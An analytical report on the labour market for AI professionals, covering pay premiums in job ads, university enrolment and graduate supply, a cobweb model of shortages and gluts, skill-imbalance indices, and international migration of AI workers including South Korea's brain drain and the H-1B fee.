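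Employers short of staff can offer better conditions instead of higher pay. Castaneda and colleagues searched American job advertisements for six benefits and found that ads for AI jobs were more likely than ads for similar jobs to promise remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. They were no more likely to offer paid leave or help with tuition fees. The differences in remote work and parental leave were largest at small firms. At the large companies in the S&P 500 share index, ads for AI jobs differed only in their language about inclusion.

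Remote work is the benefit that matters most for the pay figures. After 2022, AI jobs that offered it had a smaller pay premium than AI jobs that did not, in firms of every size. Some workers seem to accept lower pay in exchange for remote work. The researchers cite evidence that American technology workers would give up 25% of their pay on average to work remotely at least part of the time. A firm that starts allowing remote work makes those workers a much better offer without changing the advertised salary, so salaries alone can understate how hard employers are competing.

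The benefits are weaker evidence of scarcity than they seem, because remote work is common in computing jobs whether or not they involve AI. Controlling for occupation noticeably reduced the difference but did not remove it. Castaneda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe scarcity itself and cannot show that it caused the better offers.

### Has the premium kept rising?

Early signs, including Green and Lamby's weak evidence for 2017 to 2019, suggested there was no shortage. In Britain, advertised AI salaries slipped between early 2022 and mid-2023, when technology companies were cutting staff.

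In the United States, Castaneda and colleagues found that the premium fluctuated between roughly 15% and 20% before late 2022, then climbed steadily to almost 30% by the end of 2025. Pay in AI jobs therefore grew about 4% a year faster than pay in comparable jobs over those three years. Over the same period, the share of advertisements asking for AI skills rose from about 1–1.5% to nearly 3.5%. PwC's global estimate of the premium rose from 57% to 61.9% between the last two editions of its report, an increase of about 3% in relative pay. Arrow and Capron's model predicts a sustained rise like this when demand is growing fast.

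Two changes in the data could explain some of the rise. First, more American employers now state pay because of pay transparency laws, and some of the best-paying firms may have entered the figures only recently. Jaumotte and colleagues warn that the earlier salary data were patchy. Second, more advertisements for well-paid consultants and managers may now mention generative AI. Because the regressions do not hold occupation constant, this would raise the premium even if no salary changed. The rise was steepest in small firms, where, as the researchers note, an AI job may differ most from the firm's other jobs.

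Other evidence gives less support to the idea of a shortage. If scarcity came from fast growth in demand, the premium should be highest in the occupations where demand had recently grown most. Bone and colleagues tested this on 26 British occupations over six years. The premium was higher where more advertisements asked for AI skills, but it had no detectable relation to growth in demand over the previous two years. With about a hundred observations, they could have missed a modest effect. Jaumotte and colleagues found that growth in demand for AI skills had no significant effect on overall wages in American local areas. Arrow's model predicts a spillover, but there may be too few AI specialists for it to change an area's average wage.

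Raw pay premiums can be unstable, as PwC's British figures show. *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (PwC, 2026) reports a premium of 11% in 2024 and 34.2% in 2025. The press release summarises this as "Wages for workers with AI skills triple in a year", but it was the premium that tripled, and relative pay rose by about 21%. Even a 21% rise is implausibly fast for a whole country, and the 2024 premium is less than half the one Bone and colleagues found after their adjustments. A change in which jobs mentioned AI is the more likely explanation.

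The American premium probably grew between 2023 and 2025, but by less than the headline figures suggest. None of these series covers 2026, so they cannot show whether the spread of coding agents this year has raised or lowered the premium.

### The top of the market

The pay offers that make the news go to a small number of researchers with experience building the largest models. In June 2025, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies do not post such offers on job sites, so they have almost no effect on pay premiums estimated from job advertisements.

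A few very large pay packages can badly distort average pay. If 100,000 engineers each earn $200,000 and 20 of them move to packages worth $100 million, average pay rises by about 10%, even though the other 99,980 earn the same as before and the median doesn't change.

Such offers can make sense for the employer even without a general shortage. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on computing, a researcher whose method makes that computing 1% more productive is worth $100 million to it. The laboratory cannot replace that person with ten competent engineers, even if many are looking for work. High pay for the very best researchers is therefore poor evidence of whether a bank will struggle to hire a data scientist, or whether universities should train more of them.

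### Buying a company for its staff

A company that wants a whole team can buy the firm that employs it, a practice known as "acqui-hiring". Jaumotte and colleagues cite press reports that competition for AI researchers partly motivated Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 and Apple's purchases of Turi in 2016 and, later, Xnor.ai. The buyer gets people who already work well together and know things that nobody has written down. It can also avoid non-compete contracts and limits on skilled immigration.

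To see how common the motive is, the IMF team searched records of American companies' calls with investors for terms such as "labor shortages" and "talent acquisition". Mentions have become more frequent, rising markedly around the pandemic. Buyers that had used such terms in the three years before a deal asked for fewer new skills in their job advertisements afterwards, while other buyers' demand for new skills hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the deals had supplied people whom the buyers would otherwise have had to recruit.

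The measure is loose because a company that complains of labour shortages may lack warehouse staff, as many did in the pandemic, and it may have cut its hiring after a deal for unrelated reasons. Buyers in the first group had more patents after the deal, but the difference was not statistically significant and they were already innovating more beforehand. Some purchases that companies describe as a search for talent may instead be about intellectual property or market position.

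When a company buys a firm for its staff, salary data don't include all of what it spends on scarce people, because part of the price goes to the firm's founders and investors. The purchase adds nobody to the supply of AI professionals, and it may leave smaller firms with fewer to hire.

### Ability, rich employers and scarcity

Jobs requiring AI skills may pay more partly because the firms offering them are richer and pay all their staff well. Alekseeva and colleagues found that firms with many AI vacancies also paid more for their other jobs, and that demand for AI skills was higher in firms with more cash and higher research spending. This cannot be the full explanation, since Castaneda and colleagues report that the same study found a premium within individual firms and within the same job title.

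Alternatively, the premium may reflect ability. People who learn deep learning may be unusually good at mathematics, and might have earned more in any technical job. Advertisements cannot test this because they describe posts, not the people who fill them. Some of the premium could also reflect other abilities that employers want alongside AI skills. Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024), in *Complement or substitute?*, found that American AI advertisements asked more often for analytical thinking, teamwork and resilience. Among AI jobs, however, only resilience had a clear premium, of 5%, so these requirements probably explain little of the AI premium. A better test would track people's pay before and after they acquired AI skills, and compare it with the pay of colleagues who did not acquire them.

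Workers' ability and employers' wealth explain why a pay premium exists better than they explain why it grows. A growing premium suggests that demand has exceeded supply at the old salaries, but jobs may not be staying open, because employers who raise pay quickly enough can fill every post at the new salaries.

A small pay premium does not rule out a shortage. Government has the lowest premium of the eight main sectors in PwC's data, possibly only because fixed pay scales keep public employers from raising their offers.

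## How many AI workers schools and universities produce

Rising pay for AI skills should draw more students into the field, but students who choose a degree this year because of today's salaries will not graduate until about 2030. In the United States, computing departments awarded a record number of bachelor's degrees in 2025, which suggests that education systems are not the main cause of the current shortage. If they were, the number of graduates should have stayed flat while pay rose. However, new students are now turning away from computer science, so a lack of graduates may explain shortages in the early 2030s better than it explains today's.

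### Why education could be the bottleneck

Employers can advertise a new job within a day, but a bachelor's degree takes three or four years and a doctorate several more. Universities cannot shorten the route to tier 2 by much because deep learning builds on a lot of mathematics and programming.

New skills spread faster than they used to. Jaumotte and colleagues measured how long new skills took to appear in job advertisements in other American states after appearing in California's. Before 2020 the delay was often one to two years or more, but between 2020 and 2024 many states were only a few months behind. A student who began a degree in the autumn of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, met employers in 2026 who wanted experience with AI agents, which no 2022 syllabus could have covered.

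Computer science departments are also short of teachers. The University of Michigan had 748 undergraduates majoring in computer science in 2013 and 2,503 in 2023, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Nearly 1,200 students took one of Michigan's core courses in early 2024, and a teaching assistant described having to leave confused students after five minutes because a hundred others were waiting. *Bachelor's Programs*, a chapter of the Computing Research Association's yearly survey of doctorate-granting departments in the United States and Canada, reports a median of about 34 bachelor's students per tenure-track professor in 2025. The median was 41 at public universities and 23 at private ones.

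Doctoral programmes reject most applications. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, departments received about 47,000 applications in 2025 and made fewer than 6,000 offers. In a group of 63 departments that the association tracks, applications rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, mostly from abroad. Yet those departments took on 1,446 new doctoral students in computer science in 2025, down from 1,714 in 2021. People usually apply to several universities, so far fewer people are rejected than applications. Still, supervisors and funding seem to limit the number of doctorates more than student interest does.

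### Do professors leave for industry?

When companies hire AI professors, universities lose people who would have trained the next AI professionals. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that universities lost a growing number of AI professors between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear for tenured professors, top universities and specialists in deep learning.

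A university in decline might lose both its professors and its most enterprising students, which would produce the same pattern even if its teaching did not get worse. Gofman and Jin looked for such shocks to universities and cities and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the results. They favour the explanation that students learned less about AI after the professors left. However, they measured start-ups, and a university that loses its best deep learning professor may still produce as many graduates but teach them less well.

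More recent figures for computing as a whole suggest that few departing professors go to industry. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 90% of the departments that reported their losses for 2025 had lost at least one professor. Only 7.5% of the departing professors went to industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to another academic post. This average could hide heavier losses among AI specialists, who are a minority of computing professors and the ones companies want most.

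Universities lose more people at the recruitment stage. About 62% of new American doctorates in computing whose first job is known went to industry in 2025, and 32% stayed in academia. Roughly a quarter of the tenure-track posts that departments tried to fill stayed empty. Among departments with an empty post, 46% said the main reason was that candidates had turned down their offers, and 21% said they could not find anyone qualified. Universities struggle to hire mostly because other employers pay more. The number of assistant professors, the most junior rank on the tenure track, fell 6.6% in a year in the departments that the association follows, although departments expect to hire more of them next year.

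### How a shortage can turn into a glut

In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), the labour economist Richard Freeman analysed the delay between a change in pay and the resulting change in the number of graduates. High starting pay attracts many students to engineering, but they graduate about four years later, when their large class pushes pay down. Fewer students then choose engineering, and their small class pushes pay up again. The model is named after the cobweb shape this cycle makes on a graph of supply and demand.

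In an invented example, employers want to hire 200 − *w* new graduates a year, where *w* is starting pay in thousands of dollars. Each year, 20 + 0.8*w* students enrol based on pay at the time, and they graduate four years later. The market is steady at 100 graduates a year and starting pay of $100,000. A new technology then raises demand to 260 − *w*, and pay adjusts at once.

| Years after demand jumps | Graduates per year | Starting pay |
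|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $100,000 |
| 0–3 | 100 | $160,000 |
| 4–7 | 148 | $112,000 |
| 8–11 | 110 | $150,000 |
| 12–15 | 140 | $120,000 |
| 16–19 | 116 | $144,000 |
| Long run | 127 | $133,000 |

Each swing is 0.8 times as large as the one before, because an extra $1,000 in pay attracts 0.8 extra students and each extra graduate lowers pay by $1,000. If an extra $1,000 attracted more than one extra student, the swings would grow. Real pay moves more slowly than this, as Arrow and Capron pointed out, so jobs would go unfilled in the early years, and some graduates would be without work in the next few. So a single jump in demand can cause a shortage and then a glut, even if universities expand as fast as students apply.

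The example leaves out experienced workers, who greatly outnumber each graduating class and soften the swings. It also assumes students are very short-sighted. If they could work out the long-run pay, 127 would enrol straight away, and starting pay would drop to $133,000 after four years and stay there. Ryoo and Rosen (2004) found in *The Engineering Labor Market* that enrolment in American engineering courses responds strongly to career prospects, as Freeman had argued, but that students seem to look ahead to some extent, so gluts should be milder than in the table. However well students forecast, new graduates would still take four years to arrive.

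### American students and computing

Computer science enrollment in the US has fallen sharply before. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at about 170 doctorate-granting universities fell from 15,958 in 2000 to 7,915 in 2007, according to *Further Declines in Computer Science, but Turnaround May Be on the Horizon* (Schaffhauser, 2008).

The next boom was much larger. According to MarketWatch, the number of students taking four-year computer science degrees rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell to 206,442 in 2025. Its figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment records from nearly all American colleges. The Clearinghouse's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) also reports that computing enrolment fell at every level in autumn 2025, with the largest drop, 14.0%, among graduate students, while total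 enrolment rose by 1.0%.

The decline continued this autumn, with computing enrolment down by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026). Overall undergraduate enrolment still grew by 0.6%, and health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. Only about 46% of institutions had sent in data, so the numbers may change when the final report appears in January (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026). The graduate figures are also harder to interpret because new caps on student loans took effect this year.

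If enrollment in four-year computer science degree programs fell by the same 12.4%, it would now be about 181,000 students, 22% below the peak but 21% above 2018.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* also found a fall in 2025. Departments that have answered every year since 2020 had 12.9% fewer new bachelor's students in computer science, 10.3% fewer at master's level and 15.0% fewer doctoral students. The size of the fall depends on which students are counted as computing students. The next table covers a larger set of departments and adds computer engineering and information studies. For each change, it compares the same departments in 2024 and 2025.

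| Degree | New students | All students | Degrees awarded in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | +1.2% | −3.1% | 45,932 (+11.9%) |
| Master's | −15.0% | −24.9% | 27,515 (−4.4%) |
| Doctorate | −12.8% | −2.2% | 2,048 (+14.4%) |

On this wider count, the number of new undergraduates did not fall. Some students may have moved from computer science to neighbouring subjects, and the departments added in this count may have been better at attracting students. Master's and doctoral numbers fell on both counts, and the Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes at master's level.

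Students who choose data science, data analytics or AI over computer science probably still add to the future supply of AI professionals, because these subjects lead directly to AI work. By autumn 2025, almost 80,000 Americans were studying data science or data analytics, which the federal classification of courses has listed only since 2020, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. On one campus of the University of California, a new AI degree drew about one in five applications to the computer science department over two years, TechSpot reports.

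Students who drop out reduce the number of AI workers that universities produce. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0% of computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024 were back in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten most popular fields. The share in engineering was 93.1%.

Degree numbers are more encouraging because they reflect choices that students made several years earlier. In the departments that have answered the survey every year, computer science bachelor's degrees rose by 48.5% in five years, or about 8% a year, to a record 32,266. Most of those graduates chose the subject around 2021, before the rush into generative AI. The increase fits the explanation that demand has grown faster than anyone can train workers, because graduate numbers would then rise, but late. It is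 hard to reconcile with the idea that universities could not or would not expand.

The fall in new students is more puzzling because the pay premium for AI skills was rising at the time. School leavers probably care more about whether beginners can find programming jobs than about this premium, and young developers' job prospects have worsened since 2024. Some universities also restrict entry when their classes are full, so lower enrolment there may partly reflect a lack of teachers.

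Aaron Reed, head of Neumont University in Utah, told MarketWatch that the decline in enrolment could eventually create a shortage of qualified graduates. Reed has a commercial interest in selling computing degrees, but his reasoning follows Freeman's model. The number of bachelor's graduates should start to fall within a few years, and the Computing Research Association expects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s. Whether this causes a shortage depends on how many beginners employers still want once AI tools do more of the coding.

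### China, India and Europe

China trains far more scientists and engineers than the United States. CSET projected in 2021 that by 2025 Chinese universities would award over 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. These figures are projections, and only some of these graduates work on AI, but the numbers are large enough that a general lack of technical graduates is unlikely to be the cause of China's reported shortage. McKinsey found that only 8% of existing Chinese AI talent had advanced skills, which suggests that depth of training is the greater problem.

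Indian news reports usually put the number of new engineering graduates at about 1.5 million a year across all branches of engineering. According to TeamLease, most professionals who have taken extra training still lack advanced AI skills, so producing more engineers with general degrees would do little for employers who want those skills.

Jaumotte and colleagues estimated the share of young people who graduate with the "new" skills they tracked in job advertisements, and it varies widely across Europe. Seventeen of the 28 European countries in their main sample have a larger share than the United States, led by Ireland, Poland, Finland and Denmark. Germany and the Netherlands are just below the American level, and Italy, Austria and Sweden are further below it. The shares in Mexico and Brazil are about a third of those in Ireland and Poland.

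### Short conversion courses

Governments can avoid part of the delay by retraining people who already have a degree. The British government has tried this through the Office for Students, England's university regulator, which paid universities to develop master's courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects. The scheme included 1,000 scholarships of £10,000, with priority for women, Black students and disabled students, according to CRAC, the careers research centre that evaluated it.

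The Office for Students' *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence* reports that 7,600 students had enrolled on the courses by September 2023, and that the regulator expected at least 6,000 to graduate. The target had been 2,500 graduates by that autumn. Only about 950 students, or one in eight, received scholarships. Demand for the courses was clearly strong, and universities met it within about three years.

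The regulator describes its target as delivering graduates "into the UK AI and data science workforce", but counting graduates does not show how many work in AI. Some will have taken other jobs or left the country, and some would have done a similar master's without the scheme. The 6,000 graduates amount to roughly 2,000 a year, compared with the 168,000 AI vacancies that interface found in Britain over twelve months. The true need for workers is much smaller, because the vacancy count includes tier 0 jobs and openings caused by staff turnover.

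A one-year course should suit tier 1 better than tier 2, because a biologist who already knows statistics can learn enough machine learning in a year to work as a data scientist, but few could learn to design new networks in that time. In September 2022 the regulator launched a second phase that pays scholarships to students from underrepresented groups. Its evaluation uses surveys and data on what graduates do afterwards, according to the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme*.

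### Which degrees people with AI skills have

Conversion courses make sense only if people from other subjects can do AI work, and many evidently can. Jaumotte and colleagues examined nearly 18 million American career profiles. People with degrees in computing and other technical or scientific subjects had almost 60% of the AI-building skills listed, and people with other backgrounds, such as business and economics, had the rest. Skills in using AI were spread far more evenly across subjects.

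Having a degree matters more than its subject. Of the workers who listed at least one new skill of any kind, 85% had a bachelor's degree or higher, compared with 60% of those who listed none. This does not prove that a degree is necessary, since employers often insist on one and graduates may be keener to list fashionable skills. The data may also contain errors, because people describe their own abilities on their profiles and a language model assigned each person's field of study.

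Counting only computing graduates understates how many people could become AI professionals, perhaps by a wide margin for tier 1. It also overstates how many will, because most computing graduates go into ordinary software work.

### The Skill Imbalance Index

The IMF team also compared each country's supply of graduates with the demand for new skills that its economy is likely to generate. The resulting Skill Imbalance Index is positive where demand is high relative to supply.

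The researchers estimated a country's demand for new skills from its mix of occupations. For each occupation, they divided the number of American job advertisements asking for a new skill by the number of American workers, then multiplied the result by the number of workers in that occupation in the other country. They added up these figures and divided the total by the same sum for all advertisements. A country with many engineers and managers therefore scores high even if its own employers have never advertised for a new skill.

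The supply estimate uses the number of graduates in each field and assumes that the same share of them had new skills as in the United States. The annual total is multiplied by five and divided by the number of people aged 20 to 24, since that age group covers five years. With 10,000 such graduates a year and 200,000 people in the age group, the share would be 25%.

The index then takes the difference between the two ratios to the American level:

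index = (demand relative to the US − supply relative to the US) ÷ the largest such difference in any country, ignoring its sign

*The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026), an article in the IMF's magazine F&D, gives Luxembourg's ratios as 1.51 for demand and 0.32 for supply. The difference of 1.19 is the largest of any country. Each country's score is its own difference divided by 1.19, so Luxembourg scores 1. A hypothetical country with demand of 1.20 and supply of 0.90 would score 0.30 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.25.

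Luxembourg, Sweden, the Netherlands and Brazil have the highest scores, and Ireland, Poland and Australia the lowest. Only nine of the 36 countries score above the United States. Education looks most plausible as an explanation for shortages in those nine, and least plausible in the three lowest-scoring countries. Australia's low score seems at odds with Bain's forecast that up to 62,000 of its AI jobs will go unfilled in 2027.

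The index has serious limits as a guide to shortages of AI professionals:

- The United States scores zero by construction, because both of its ratios are 1. A country that scores zero could have a severe shortage if the United States has one too.
- Every country gets American skill patterns. If Polish computing graduates learn more or less than American ones, or Brazilian engineers use older methods, the index misses it.
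- The graduate data end in 2021, and the researchers assumed the same graduation rates for 2022 and 2023. The index therefore leaves out the recent record classes.
- It counts a country's own graduates and ignores migration. Luxembourg relies heavily on foreign-born workers, and many young Luxembourgers study abroad, so its extreme score says little about how hard its firms find it to hire. Ireland's graduates, meanwhile, may leave.
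- It covers all new skills. Among the fastest-growing in 2024 were generative AI in five of the six countries examined, but also TikTok in Britain and industrial dishwashers in Germany.

The last problem is less serious than it looks. When the researchers recalculated the index for IT skills alone, Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands still came top, and Ireland, Poland and Australia still came bottom. Other evidence on AI jobs partly matches the index. In interface's data, the Netherlands had one of the highest shares of AI vacancies in tier 2, while Finland, which scores low on the index, had about seven tier 1 workers for every vacancy.

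Employers' reports of hiring difficulty match the index poorly. Greece is only two places below Finland near the bottom of the ranking, but 84% of Greek employers told ManpowerGroup that they struggled to fill jobs, compared with 60% in Finland. German employers reported difficulty much more often than American ones, although Germany scores slightly below the United States. Brazil fits better, with a high score and the second-highest share of employers who had trouble finding IT and data skills in 2024. The poor match does not prove that either ranking is wrong, because ManpowerGroup asked about every kind of job and the IMF team did not survey employers. But a lack of graduates with new skills does not explain why employers report more difficulty in some countries than in others.

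The same researchers built a Skill Readiness Index for 23 countries to measure how well each could train people in future. It gives equal weight to graduates with new IT skills, graduates with other new skills, adults' participation in job-related training, and adults' scores in tests of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. On each measure, an average country scores 0.5, and a country one standard deviation above average scores about 0.67. Ireland, Finland and Denmark score highest, and Chile, Italy and Hungary score lowest.

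The Netherlands ranks eighth for readiness, ahead of the United States, and Sweden ranks eleventh, but the Dutch and Swedish scores for demand relative to supply are among the highest. Both countries have strong adult training, so retraining current workers may help employers there sooner than new degree courses would.

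## How migration moves AI workers between countries

A country can train many AI professionals and still have a shortage, because losing even a small share of them to emigration each year can greatly reduce the workforce over time. Suppose universities in a hypothetical country supply 3,000 AI professionals a year, and 3% of the AI workforce retires or changes field each year. The workforce settles at 100,000, the size at which 3% is 3,000 people. If another 2% emigrate each year, it eventually settles at 60,000, which is 40% smaller.

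Pay explains much of what draws AI workers abroad. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study of where AI professionals trained and where they now work, gives a median software salary of $12,000 in India and $131,450 in the United States. Indian firms can also lose workers to foreign employers within India. Bengaluru has more than 207,000 AI professionals, over twice as many as any American city, but it also has more than 880 offices where multinationals do technical work, and local start-ups have to outbid them for the same engineers.

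### Estimating flows from LinkedIn profiles

Border officials record arrivals and visas but seldom record whether a migrant has AI skills, so most estimates of AI migration come from LinkedIn. The company identifies members with AI engineering skills, counts how many move into and out of each country, and divides the difference by the country's total number of members. If a country with two million members gains 900 AI professionals and loses 500, its net gain is 400, or 2 per 10,000 members.

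*The AI Workforce*, the article that sets out LinkedIn's method, defines who counts as AI talent but not what counts as a move between countries. This matters for students, because someone who leaves India as a biology graduate and learns machine learning in Toronto might count as a loss of AI talent for India, or not as a loss for any country. LinkedIn members also update their profiles late, and some never do.

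Migration data from professional networking sites has its biggest gap in China, where few people use them. An engineer who returns from California to Shenzhen may leave the old address on their profile, and the data would then miss the move.

Changes in a dataset can also look like migration. Interface compared profiles from April 2024 and September 2025 and found that the Chinese-trained share of Singapore's AI workforce had fallen from 15.3% to 10.8%. If nobody else had come or gone, a third of the Chinese-trained workers would have had to leave within 17 months. Over the same period, the study's Revelio Labs database shrank from 659 million people to 616 million. Some Chinese-trained workers probably did go home, since their share also fell in France and the United States, but part of the drop may come from the profiles that disappeared.

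### Which countries gain and lose

In 2024 Luxembourg, Switzerland, Ireland and Germany attracted more AI talent than they lost, while Israel, India and Hungary had net losses, according to OECD figures based on LinkedIn data. Stanford HAI published newer LinkedIn figures in 2026, but two of its charts, one showing the 15 countries with the largest gains and the other showing 50 countries, give different values for what appears to be the same measure in 2025. Stanford HAI does not explain the discrepancy beside the charts.

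| Country | Net gain per 10,000 members, 15-country chart | Net gain per 10,000 members, 50-country chart |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 5.23 | 7.76 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Switzerland | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Canada | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| United States | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| United Kingdom | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Ireland | Not in the top 15 | 2.48 |
| Israel | Not in the top 15 | −1.01 |
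| India | Not in the top 15 | −1.28 |
| Hungary | Not in the top 15 | −2.74 |

The 50-country chart matches the OECD data on the direction of all seven flows, so it may contain older data. It is unclear whether Ireland is among the countries that gain the most AI workers, and Canada's figure is not a sound basis for policy. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates lead on both charts.

The flows are also small relative to existing AI workforces. AI talent makes up 1.6% of LinkedIn members in Luxembourg, or 160 in every 10,000, so migration adds between 3% and 5% to its AI workforce each year. Israel, which has the world's highest concentration of AI talent, loses about 0.5% of its AI workforce a year, and India loses about 1.3%. But the share of Indian LinkedIn members with AI skills rose by 120% between 2019 and 2025, or about 14% a year. Some of that growth comes from people adding fashionable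 skills to their profiles, but India is clearly gaining AI professionals much faster than it loses them.

### Flows into the United States

The best evidence on advanced researchers comes from Zeki, a data company that identifies people by their papers, models and other output instead of what they list on a profile. Stanford HAI used its data to estimate net flows of leading AI authors and inventors among 21 countries, not including China. The American net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both averaged over twelve months, but was still the largest of the 21. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9, and Canada had a net loss of 7.1.

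*Inside the AI Index* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including a drop of 80% in the last year alone. The underlying chapter reports net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can collapse while arrivals barely change. For example, if 1,000 researchers arrive and 675 leave, the net gain is 325. If 900 arrive the next year and 874 leave, the net gain is 26, a fall of 92%, although arrivals fell by only a tenth. American employers should worry about recruitment from abroad if arrivals fell, and about keeping people if departures rose.

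Interface found that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the period its data cover. It also reports that the share of American workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. This is presumably a share of people changing jobs, since 6% of all American workers cannot have emigrated.

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang reach a different conclusion in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They report that the United States and China are pulling further ahead of other countries in both training and recruiting the best AI researchers, while Europe is losing ground. Both findings could be true, because Interface counts some 1.6 million technical workers of every level, while Ma and Yang look at an elite. Ordinary engineers may be moving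 to Amsterdam and Munich while the best-known researchers stay in California. Zeki's figures fall somewhere between the two, with the United States still in the lead but with a much smaller inflow.

### The ranking that puts the United States and Canada first

In November 2026, trade magazines reported that North America dominates global AI talent. Mortgage Professional's *Canada, US dominate global AI talent* (2026) attributes the ranking to the 2026 Global Workforce Specialization Index, from the analytics firm Ataraxis. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 had already reported the same scores in August, in *美國AI人才仍獨佔鰲頭 然全球競爭差距正加速縮小* (2026).

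Ataraxis scores 32 countries on the size of their AI workforce (40% of the total), its size relative to population (35%) and "service-delivery readiness" (25%). The United States scores 100. Canada scores 58.3 (0.40 × 54.7 + 0.35 × 39.9 + 0.25 × 90), and the same formula gives India 57.6. More than a third of Canada's and India's totals comes from service-delivery readiness, which is relevant to companies choosing where to outsource work but doesn't measure the number of AI professionals. A firm called Ataraxis Management, probably the same one, also publishes an outsourcing index, which Unity Communications' *Philippines Places 5th Globally, 2nd in Southeast Asia on AI Readiness Index* (2026) cites.

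Canada's second place depends on the index's weights. Moving five points of weight from density to size would put India (61.3) ahead of Canada (59.1). The index also doesn't measure migration, so a country could rank second while its researchers were leaving, as Zeki's data suggest Canada's were in 2025.

### South Korea

South Korea is the best-documented case of a country with both low pay for AI workers and emigration. *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals* (2025), a paper by Bank of Korea economists, uses Revelio's profiles of about 1.1 million people who had worked in Korea since 2010. It counts anyone with at least one AI skill as an AI worker, a looser definition than LinkedIn's. By that definition, Korea had about 57,000 AI workers in 2024, and they earned about 6% more than other workers.

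Park Geunyong, Seo Donghyun, Oh Samil and Han Jinsu put the salary premium for AI workers at nearly 25% in the United States, 18% in Canada, and around 15% in Britain, France and Australia, as Asia Business Daily reports in *"They Might All Be Lost Abroad"... With Only a 6% Salary Premium* (2025). About 11,000 Korean AI professionals worked abroad in 2024, including 6,300 in the United States, according to ZUM News' *Low pay for AI talent is driving skilled workers overseas, BOK warns* (2025). Korea lost more AI workers than it gained in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, when the pandemic closed borders, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025).

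The 11,000 are 16% of the total only if they are added to the 57,000, since 11 ÷ 68 is 16% and 11 ÷ 57 is 19%. Other workers are about six percentage points less likely to be abroad. The economists' summary also mentions a gap of 27 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the six, and the smaller figure is safer to use.

A low wage premium for AI skills should make AI workers more likely to emigrate than their compatriots. If Koreans without AI skills could earn 50% more in America, those with AI skills could earn about 77% more, because the premium is 25% there and 6% in Korea (1.5 × 1.25 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.77). The larger share of AI workers abroad fits this, and Oh calls low pay one of the main reasons for the outflow.

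It is not proof, though, because about 58% of Korea's AI workers have a master's degree or doctorate, and highly educated people emigrate more in any field. Another Bank of Korea study, which Asia Business Daily also covered, surveyed over 2,700 people and found that 42.9% of the country's science and engineering staff were considering work abroad. Engineers with no AI skills evidently think about leaving too. A better test would compare AI workers with equally educated engineers, or measure how departures change when Korean firms raise their offers.

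The 6% is also uncertain because people do not list their salaries on LinkedIn, so the pay in profile data is estimated. In the economists' own survey of companies, small and medium-sized firms said they already paid AI professionals 13.8% extra and would go to 18.2%. Large and mid-sized firms, about 69% of which plan to hire more AI staff, complained of too few experienced people and of high salary expectations. Firms that complain about salary expectations can find candidates but are reluctant to pay what they ask. Korea may well have a shortage at Korean pay, then, and emigration helps sustain it, because firms in Seoul compete for workers with firms in California whether or not their pay scales allow for it.

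### When visas become scarce

Data on migration flows cannot isolate the effect of a policy change, because pay, politics and hiring all change at the same time. The strongest causal evidence concerns the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, which employers must apply for and the government caps. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), the Wharton economist Britta Glennon studied the drop in the yearly cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She compared multinationals that had relied heavily on the visas with others that had not, and also used years in which a lottery decided which firms got them.

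Firms that were refused visas for workers hired more people at their foreign offices, mainly in Canada, India and China. On average they added less than half a job abroad for each visa refused, while the most international firms added close to one. The study covers all kinds of skilled workers in years well before the AI boom, but the same effect should apply to AI workers, because a multinational that can't bring an engineer to Seattle can employ them at its office in Bengaluru. Start-ups and hospitals without foreign offices don't have this option.

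In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. Official guidance limited the fee to new petitions, and mainly to those for people outside the country, although Interface describes it as also covering extensions of existing visas. This limit spared most foreign students whom American firms hire straight from American universities, a common route into AI work. The original order was to last twelve months unless the president extended it.

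An initial H-1B normally lasts three years, so the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. It would add 11% to the cost of a researcher paid $300,000 and 37% to the cost of a data analyst paid $90,000. The fee would therefore probably deter tier 1 hiring from abroad much more than tier 2 hiring, and push large firms towards the offshoring that Glennon found.

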